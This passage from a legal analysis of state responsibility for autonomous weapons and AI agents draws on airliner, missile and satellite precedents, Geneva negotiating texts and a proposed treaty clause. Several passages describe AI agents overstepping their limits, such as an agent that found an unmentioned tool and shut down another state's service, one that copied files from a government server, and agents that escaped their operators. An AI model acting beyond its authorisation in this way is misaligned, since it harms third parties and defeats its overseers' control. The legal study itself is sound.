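Ukraine first denied that its missile was involved. President Leonid Kuchma later accepted that "Ukraine was at fault" (quoted in Novikova and Kuts, 2021, *Legal consequences for the state arising from the use of weapons*). The Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-led body that investigates air accidents in former Soviet republics, found that the missile had brought down the airliner by accident, and a Ukrainian commission reached the same conclusion. The commission's head, Oleksandr Chaly, blamed a "tragic and fatal convergence of circumstances" and said that Ukraine admitted responsibility and would pay (RFE/RL, 2002). The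 defence ministry, which relatives of the dead were suing, still maintained that nobody had established the cause.

Israel initially asked for about $1 million per victim, and for nearly two years Ukraine offered $16,000. In November 2003 they settled on $200,000. Ukraine later agreed to pay the same for the Russian victims, which brought the total for 40 Israelis and 38 Russians to $15.6 million. VOA's *Ukraine to Pay Compensation for Shooting Down Sibir Airliner* (2003) reports that Israel's chief negotiator, Alan Baker, described the money as a lump sum to help the families with their future lives. The agreement with Israel made the payment *ex gratia*, meaning as a favour rather than a legal duty. It also stated that Ukraine was not legally responsible for the accident, although Chaly had admitted responsibility a year earlier.

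Four Israeli families rejected the money and sued for $1.1 million each. A Kyiv appeals court dismissed their case in August 2007 without considering what had caused the crash, according to the Kyiv Post. Ukraine's lawyer now denied that the missile had hit the aircraft. He cited discrepancies in the recorded launch time and argued that metal balls found in some of the bodies could have come from any explosive device. In 2011 another court rejected the airline's claim of $15.32 million for the aircraft, the Kyiv Post reported. Both rulings came from Ukraine's own courts, so they do not settle whether Ukraine wronged Israel or Russia under international law.

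Ukraine sometimes disputed the facts and sometimes disputed its legal responsibility. It does not seem to have argued that the missile stopped being Ukraine's once it strayed from its intended target. That argument would have had little chance of success, because soldiers had launched the missile and the hit followed directly from the launch.

### The Azerbaijani airliner and the ban on using weapons

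A better argument for Ukraine would have been that it had breached no rule. Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States adopted it in 1984, after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner. *Aerial Incident of 25 December 2024* (Mutalov, 2026) argues that a state can breach this rule without intent or negligence, and that a reasonable mistake could at most reduce the compensation.

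Mutalov was writing about Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, which Russian air defences hit over Chechnya in December 2024. It crashed in Kazakhstan, and 38 of the 67 people on board died. In Mutalov's view, the act was plainly Russia's because everything its air-defence forces do is attributable to it, even if the soldiers violated their duties. The act would also be Russia's if a local Chechen force had fired the missiles.

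Mutalov's reading applies to a crew that fires at an airliner after mistaking it for a drone. It applies less clearly to Flight 1812, because a missile fired at a drone is not obviously a weapon used "against" an airliner. If "against" implies aiming, Ukraine may have complied with Article 3 *bis* even if it planned the exercise carelessly. A learning system that switched targets after launch would raise the same problem. Its deployers could say they had used it against something else, and the injured state would then need a rule that forbids the result regardless of the intended target.

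Russia's explanation of the Azerbaijani crash also shifted from outside causes towards its own equipment. Its aviation authority at first suggested a bird strike. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin referred to a Ukrainian drone and a "technical malfunction" of the air-defence system, and he promised compensation, according to The Insider. Two months later Russian investigators closed the criminal case without holding anyone accountable. In April 2026 the two countries announced a settlement that included compensation. Azerbaijan's *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) attributes the crash to "the unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace.

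That phrase would suit a learning system equally well. It attributes the crash to a machine and describes it as unintended, without identifying who fired or which rule Russia broke. Azerbaijan could accept it as an acknowledgement of Russia's part, and Russia could accept it because it describes an accident.

### The BrahMos missile in Pakistan

At 6:43 pm on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected a fast-moving object inside India. The object turned towards Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu seven minutes later. It was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody, though it damaged some property.

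India acknowledged the launch on 11 March, after Pakistan's military had made it public. It blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, called the incident deeply regrettable and ordered an inquiry. In August the inquiry found instead that three air force officers had departed from standard operating procedures, which led to the accidental firing. The government dismissed all three.

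Pakistan had demanded a joint investigation from the start. It asked what safeguards India had against accidental launches, what path the missile had taken, whether it had a self-destruct mechanism and why India kept missiles ready to fire during maintenance. It also asked why India had not warned it immediately, and whether the armed forces or "rogue elements" had been handling the missile. In August it rejected the Indian findings as inadequate and repeated its demand. India did not agree to a joint investigation and is not known to have paid anything.

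The question about rogue elements concerned attribution. If outsiders had seized the missile, India could have argued that the launch was not its act, but its inquiry ruled this out by naming its own officers. Under Article 7, the launch was still attributable to India even though the officers had departed from procedure. A malfunction would not have helped India much either, because its air force had kept the missile ready to fire and was working on it when it launched.

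The new explanation did matter to the question of care. A malfunction can happen to a careful air force, whereas a departure from procedure means that someone in the state's service did not do what the state considered necessary. Governments should be equally cautious about a state's first report that its software acted by itself. Investigators may later find that somebody had removed a limit or skipped a test, but the injured state will learn this only if the deploying state investigates and publishes what it finds.

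India did not discuss whether it had broken international law. Pakistan had a good claim that the missile violated its sovereignty, since it flew through Pakistani airspace and caused damage on the ground. On Schmitt's account, that claim does not require intent. A 2005 agreement between the two countries requires notice of ballistic missile tests but does not cover cruise missiles or accidents. Pakistan could also have relied on the Corfu Channel case to argue that India should have warned it as soon as India knew of the launch. Seven minutes may have been too short for a warning to prevent the impact, but a call that evening could have reduced the risk that Pakistan would mistake the accident for an attack.

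### Cosmos 954

In September 1977, the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a reconnaissance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It soon malfunctioned, and on 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada. Radioactive debris fell on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canada's statement of claim, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), records that all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some of them lethally.

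The Soviet ambassador explained on the day of the crash that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry. The satellite had therefore done something its makers had designed it not to do. But the Soviet Union did not deny that the satellite was its own. It had notified the United Nations of the launch, and its representatives later confirmed that the debris came from Cosmos 954.

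The search and clean-up cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed only the extra costs of the operation, C$6,041,174.70, and left out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim. The official text of the protocol, published by the Government of Canada (1981), calls this a "full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" and does not mention fault or liability.

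Canada's main legal argument was that it did not have to show fault. Under Article II of the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable to pay compensation" for damage its space object causes on the surface of the earth. Canada also argued that absolute liability for high-risk activities had become a general principle of law, which would apply even without a treaty.

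Canada also alleged a wrongful act, claiming that the satellite had violated its sovereignty by "the mere fact of the trespass". Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, considered this claim extremely weak, because the precedents on cross-border pollution all concerned serious harm. They also cited a newspaper's count of at least 45 earlier cases of one country's space debris landing in another. The only known casualty was a Cuban cow, and they found no sign that any of these cases led to a formal legal claim.

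Canada also complained about the conduct of Soviet officials. The Soviet Union had expected the satellite to come down that day but had not warned Canada, and it took weeks to answer urgent questions about the reactor. Even if the malfunction was nobody's fault, officials had decided what to tell Canada and when.

### Liability without wrongdoing

Canada's two main arguments illustrate the difference between responsibility for a wrongful act and liability for damage. Responsibility requires a breach. The responsible state must end the breach if it is continuing and make full reparation, and the injured state may be entitled to take countermeasures. Under the Space Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for damage its satellite causes on the ground even without a breach, since launching a satellite is lawful.

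Canada therefore had to show that the object was Soviet and had caused damage, but did not have to identify a careless engineer or a forbidden act. Under a similar rule for learning systems, no one would need to ask what the operators foresaw, and the deploying state's test records would matter much less.

The convention also largely avoids the problem of attributing a company's conduct to a state. A state counts as a launching state if an object is launched from its territory or facility, even if a private firm owns the object. If an equivalent rule had covered AI agents, Australia might have had a claim against the United States without having to show that anyone in the American government had directed OpenAI.

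However, the convention limits liability to death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property, so Canada had to argue that contaminated land counted as damaged property. State B would have a harder argument to make if the shutdown had interrupted its hospitals' messaging service without breaking any equipment, and Australia's argument over copied statistics would be harder still. The convention also requires fault when one satellite damages another in space, because both owners have chosen to take part in a risky activity. States that deployed learning agents against each other's networks might want a similar exception.

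Absolute liability does not arise simply because a machine is dangerous. Canada could rely on Article II because both countries were parties to the treaty. Its argument that absolute liability had become a general principle remains untested, because no tribunal ruled on the claim and the settlement did not adopt the argument.

### What payments without admission prove

These three cases are weak evidence of customary law. When a state pays while expressly denying any obligation, the payment may be evidence of practice, but it is poor evidence that the state thought the law required it to pay. Schwartz and Berlin note that the Cosmos settlement "did not expressly acknowledge legal liability", and the agreement between Ukraine and Israel denied liability. India expressed regret, but that does not establish that it thought it owed Pakistan anything.

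More cases make the pattern less clear. Novikova and Kuts examined ten airliner disasters between 1954 and 2020. China accepted responsibility for shooting down a Cathay Pacific aircraft in 1954 and paid the £367,000 that Britain had asked for. Bulgaria first agreed to compensate the victims after it shot down an Israeli airliner in 1955, then refused to accept responsibility and made an *ex gratia* payment. Israel made such a payment in 1973 after its fighters shot down a Libyan airliner, and the United States made one over Iran Air Flight 655. The Soviet Union paid nothing for either of the two Korean airliners it attacked.

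States also changed their legal arguments depending on whether they were the victim or the accused. Israel had argued in the Bulgarian case that a state must not shoot down an airliner that strays into its airspace, but in 1973 it defended its own attack on an airliner on security grounds. Similarly, a government might demand compensation when a foreign AI agent damages its networks, but call it an unavoidable malfunction when its own agent does the same.

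A state may pay for many reasons, such as sympathy for the families, a wish to repair relations, or an expectation of losing in court, and a settlement without admission does not reveal which applied. A refusal to admit responsibility is equally weak evidence that no duty existed, because a government can believe it broke the law and still prefer not to say so in writing.

In the public record of the three disputes, none of the governments is known to have argued that a malfunction meant there had been no act of state. This is one piece of evidence against an attribution gap. It does not prove that the governments thought the argument would fail, because they had other ways to limit their exposure. But their silence gives no support to a state that wants to make the argument about a learning system.

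The machines were also easier to identify than software would be. One fragment of Cosmos 954 had Cyrillic lettering, and Pakistan had begun tracking the BrahMos while it was still over India. Even so, six years after the crash of Flight 1812, and after paying most of the compensation, Ukraine was still able to contest in court what had brought the plane down.

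## Negotiated text on autonomous weapons and a proposed treaty clause

The settlements over the missiles and the satellite created no rule that a later victim of a learning system could invoke. States could write such a rule into a treaty. They have come closest in Geneva, where they have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Scholars have also proposed rules, including a treaty clause for autonomous cyber weapons.

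### What states accepted before 2026

In 2019 the convention's parties adopted eleven guiding principles. One of them is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapons system, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. This principle rules out blaming the machine, but it does not specify who is accountable. A state could claim to satisfy it by disciplining an officer without compensating the country it had harmed.

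The parties' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) addressed states directly in its 2022 report, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes. The group agreed that every internationally wrongful act of a state, including one that may involve such weapons, "entails international responsibility of that State". This closely follows the first of the Articles on State Responsibility, so it created no new rule. It also presupposes a wrongful act, so State A could accept it and still deny that its agent's shutdown of the telecom service was an act of state, or that it breached an obligation. But the governments could have added an exception for cases in which the machine chose the target, and they did not.

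The group's later working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more specific. Under it, states and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS" across a weapon's whole life cycle. Choosing a system, setting its limits and leaving it running are all such decisions. A state could read "decisions" more narrowly and reply that nobody decided on the harmful step, but the reference to the life cycle would make little sense if only the last moment counted. The broader reading is close to Boutin's view that responsibility can rest on earlier human conduct.

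The same draft would require states to have internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may violate the law of armed conflict. These procedures would produce the evidence an injured state needs, but the draft does not oblige anyone to hand it over.

### The text of September 2026 and software that harms nobody physically

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening (quoted in Aurel Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

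The description depends on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said for the record shortly before the adoption that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them and that a system's purpose or primary function does not matter. A system that can kill therefore remains a lethal autonomous weapon even when someone uses it only to damage equipment.

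Software that cannot kill falls outside the text. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal could run commands and copy files on a statistics server, which is not engaging a target with lethal results. State A's agent is harder to classify, because hospitals used the service it shut down to direct ambulances, so an outage could lead to a death. State A would answer that the description requires a weapon among the components, and that a patient who dies because an ambulance came late has not been "engaged". This seems the better reading, because otherwise any program that could switch off a power supply would be a lethal weapon.

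However, the text might cover more software than its drafters expected. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", whereas the adopted report only requires them to operate together. The chair thought the meaning was unchanged. Sari doubts this, because in a military network a sensor may find a target, a program may check it and a third system may fire, and these roles can change from one engagement to the next. It may be impossible to tell in advance which combination will count as a weapon. This matters for a learning system that uses whatever it can reach. If an agent managing a base's supplies gained access to the controls of an armed drone, the agent and the drone might together become a lethal autonomous weapon that nobody had reviewed as one.

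The convention also applies to armed conflict, so a peacetime intrusion would normally fall outside it whatever the software could do.

### Whether the text covers acts outside an authorised task

Some provisions address systems that exceed their task. The 2025 draft called on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning", and to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Just before the report was adopted, Turkey said it understood paragraph 36(d) to mean that a weapon may still perform autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised beforehand. This suggests that the adopted report kept a provision on mission parameters in that paragraph.

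These measures are preventive and do not determine who is responsible if a system gets past the limits a careful state has set. A system can also widen its scope without modifying any parameter. State A's agent did so without rewriting its instructions, by finding a tool they did not mention.

Other provisions would help an injured state establish a breach and prove it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reviewed a July 2026 draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Paragraph 32 of that draft prohibited using a weapon if its effects in attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law of armed conflict requires. A state could breach this rule simply by deploying an unpredictable system, so an injured state would not need to show that anyone had chosen the target. Paragraph 39(c) required the weapon's operation to be predictable,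 reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability would matter most to an injured state, provided it could see the records.

The ICRC also wanted to restore a limit from earlier drafts that allowed states to use these weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Without that limit, a system has to determine how people are using an object at a particular moment, which makes errors more likely. For example, a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

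### The status of the text after the November conference

The text probably adds no obligations to existing law. Turkey stated for the record that the group's elements create no new obligations, that "must" only restates duties a state already has, and that the references to human control set no new legal standard. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week after the adoption, shows how far apart the governments remained. Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

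The convention's parties met in November to decide what to do with the report. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules. The convention decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia.

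An injured state could therefore cite the Geneva text only as evidence of how governments understand existing law. Turkey limited even that use by stating that accepting the text did not mean recognising its provisions as settled customary law.

### A model clause for autonomous cyber weapons

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a clause covering the software that the Geneva text mostly leaves out. They define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that, within a state's authorisation, selects targets from a set and chooses actions against them without real-time human approval of each engagement. The definition does not require physical harm.

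Under the clause, a state that authorises such a system is responsible for harm from its autonomous action "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", even if no human helped choose the target. The state escapes responsibility if it demonstrates both that the score for human control exceeded a threshold at deployment and that the harm came from an action "outside the system's programmed operational parameters".

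The authorisation is what officials permitted, probably in a classified document. The programmed parameters are the limits the makers built into the software. Either can be wider than the other.

| Harmful act | Within programmed parameters | Outside programmed parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Within the authorisation | State responsible | State responsible unless it shows adequate control |
| Outside the authorisation | Clause does not apply | Clause does not apply |

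A widening of scope will often fall in the bottom row. Suppose State A authorised its agent to operate on government networks only. The shutdown in State B was outside that authorisation, so B gets nothing under the clause, and A does not even have to show that it controlled the agent well. If A had authorised the agent to stop attacks by any available means, the shutdown would have been within the authorisation and A would probably be responsible. The result depends on the wording of a secret document that A wrote. Governments would have a reason to authorise very little on paper while giving the software access to much more.

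The exemption applies only where the authorisation is wider than the programming. For instance, officials might authorise action against any server that attacks the ministry, while programmers restrict the software to a list of 50 servers. The exemption would apply if the software then disabled an attacking server that was not on the list. If the two limits coincide, no act can be within the authorisation but outside the programming, so the exemption never applies.

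Article 7 leads to the opposite result, since an organ that exceeds its authority still acts for the state. Nayak and colleagues themselves base attribution on Article 4 and explain that, for a military cyber command, it does not matter who controlled the particular action, but their clause is narrower than that. They may have intended it to supplement the general rules, in which case State B could still rely on those rules. But they did not write this into the clause, and special rules that states agree among themselves override the Articles on State Responsibility. State A could therefore argue that a treaty written for these weapons had replaced Article 7 for their use.

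Deleting the reference to the authorisation would not be enough. The exemption would then protect a state whose well-controlled system had left its programmed parameters, and Article 7 contains no such exemption. To be consistent with Article 7, the clause would have to drop both limits or say expressly that the general rules on attribution still apply.

The wording also leaves unclear whether responsibility requires a breach. The clause makes a state responsible for "harm" without requiring that the harm violate an obligation. Taken literally, it would cover a state that used such a system in wartime to disable an enemy's military radar, which may be lawful. If the clause assumes a breach, it settles only attribution, and the disputes over intent and care remain.

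It is more helpful on proof, because the deploying state must show that it qualifies for the exemption. Nayak and colleagues also propose that states deposit the findings of their weapons reviews with the ICRC within 90 days of a system being ready for use. Depositing authorisations in the same way would at least prevent a government from rewriting their limits after an accident.

### Calculating the control score

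The control score is a weighted average of five scores between 0 and 1. Nayak and colleagues give Stuxnet the following values.

| Aspect of control | Requirement for full marks | Weight | Stuxnet's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The state has analysed the system's behaviour in all expected conditions | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.1500 |
| Prediction | The state can list the targets in advance | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.1375 |
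| Override | A designated operator can stop the system at any time | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.0870 |
| Time | Hours pass before a visible action becomes irreversible | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.0350 |
| Audit | Logs survive, and people outside the unit can review them | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0300 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.4395 |

The total rounds to 0.44. The threshold is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian and R is the minimum acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With π at 0.85 and R at 15, the threshold is 0.595 + 0.28, or 0.875. For a wholly civilian target such as a hospital, π is 1 and the threshold rises to 0.98.

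Stuxnet falls well short of the 0.875 threshold, and even full marks for both understanding and prediction would raise its total only to about 0.65. Its prediction score looks too low, since its payload attacked only one configuration of equipment, although its makers had much less control over where it spread.

For a system near the threshold, the outcome would depend on weights and scores that have no firm basis. Nayak and colleagues call them illustrative and acknowledge that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. They also scored a hypothetical defensive system with a kill switch, full logs and regular legislative review at 0.91. Three separate runs of a language model applied the same criteria and scored it between 0.80 and 0.82. A state that relied on the 0.91 score could expect its opponent to present a lower one.

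An average also lets high scores offset a low one. A system with full marks on everything except override, where it scores 0.60, gets a total of 0.88 and passes the 0.875 threshold, although its operators could not reliably stop it. Nayak and colleagues recognise this and want a separate check on each aspect, but their clause mentions only the total. If the target is certainly military, π is 0 and the threshold falls to 0.28. Stuxnet would pass at that level, even though its makers had no way to reach it inside Natanz.

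A further difficulty is that the clause uses the score at deployment, but a system that keeps learning may become much harder to predict over the following months. A state would then be relying on an outdated assessment. Defensive systems would also tend to score badly, because they are useful precisely when they act faster than a human could intervene. Nayak and colleagues leave open whether such systems should have a different threshold.

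### War torts and strict liability

A strict-liability rule would avoid both the control score and the argument over how carefully the state had prepared. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a related idea, "war torts", in a 2016 law review article. An autonomous weapon may do something that would be a war crime if a person had intended it, even though nobody had the necessary intent. Under Crootof's proposal, a serious violation of the law of armed conflict is a wrong for which the state is liable, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime.

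The proposal mainly concerns breach, because it separates the violation from the guilty mind that a criminal conviction requires. It adds little to attribution. Malik and colleagues, who cite Crootof on the lack of intent, consider that Article 4 already attributes an operation to the state whose organ fields the system. The proposal also would not help an injured state discover whose weapon was involved. Its main weakness here is that it covers only serious violations in armed conflict. It would not cover a defensive agent that cuts off a messaging service in peacetime, or one that copies another government's files.

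Other forms of strict liability could apply in peacetime. Deeks's version for the use of force keeps the existing prohibition and removes an excuse, so liability would still depend on a breach, whereas a rule modelled on the Space Liability Convention would impose liability without one.

A rule modeled on space law would need a substitute for the launching state. A cyber command can rent a server abroad in minutes, so if the state where the software runs were liable, it might have to pay for damage caused by a program it did not know about. Making the deploying state liable would be fairer, but would bring back the problem of identifying that state.

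The main objection to strict liability is that it gives states more reason to conceal their systems. If a state cannot defend itself by showing that it took care, its only good defence is to deny that the system was its own. The Soviet Union had no hope of denying that Cosmos 954 was its satellite, because it had notified the United Nations of the launch, but denial is a realistic option for software running on rented machines. Strict liability would work best for systems that states had registered beforehand, and governments are unlikely to register covert systems.

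It is also politically difficult, because governments that would not commit in Geneva to negotiating binding rules on weapons are unlikely to accept open-ended liability for their cyber operations. Supporters can still fairly argue that a careful state would have fewer accidents and so pay less often.

### Technical, operational and command attribution

Strict liability depends on the injured state being able to identify the deployer. Malik and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the model clause, divide that task into three levels. Technical attribution establishes which state's system carried out the operation. Operational attribution uses a documented record of the authorisation to identify the unit or commander who configured and activated the system. Command attribution requires that a commander knew, or should have known, what kinds of things the system would do, and failed to take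 reasonable steps to keep it within the law.

The scheme is mostly about proof, and its strength is that success at one level does not imply success at another. Malik and colleagues find good technical evidence for Stuxnet and NotPetya, but no public evidence that would satisfy the other two levels. They consider command attribution unresolvable for Volt Typhoon because no public record describes the Chinese chain of command.

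The scheme is too strict, however, as a test of state responsibility. Under Article 4, it is enough to show that an operation came from a country's armed forces, without naming the unit or producing the order. Malik and colleagues cite Article 4 as the basis of operational attribution, but their requirement of a documented authorisation would let a state benefit from withholding its records.

The definition of technical attribution has a similar flaw. It requires forensic evidence that the system was under the state's "effective control", the phrase international courts use for private groups. Forensic evidence can show where code came from and which servers it used, but is much less likely to show who could have stopped it. An agent that had escaped its operators might not meet this test, though that is when the victim would most need to hold the state responsible.

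Command attribution concerns individuals and comes from Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, which makes commanders liable for crimes by their forces. A state can be responsible even if no commander is guilty, so B would not have to reach this level. It would also be hard to reach. Malik and colleagues cite the Blaškić case, in which the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The Rome Statute sets a broader standard for military commanders, but an agent may act so fast that nobody is warned before the harm occurs. An officer who had read reports of earlier escapes, like those OpenAI's staff received before the Hugging Face intrusion, would have less of an excuse.

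Malik and colleagues add a domestic procedure because the deploying state holds most of the missing evidence. Within 72 hours of authorising an offensive system that could affect civilian infrastructure, a government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to secret material. The notice would include the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the reviewers in closed session and would publish a redacted summary. At most one of the six oversight bodies they examined could lawfully receive such a notice today. The requirement also excludes purely defensive tools, so State A would not have had to report its agent.

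For offensive systems, the notice would at least commit a government, before anything went wrong, to an account of what it had authorised. Under the model clause, though, a narrowly worded account would still protect the government.
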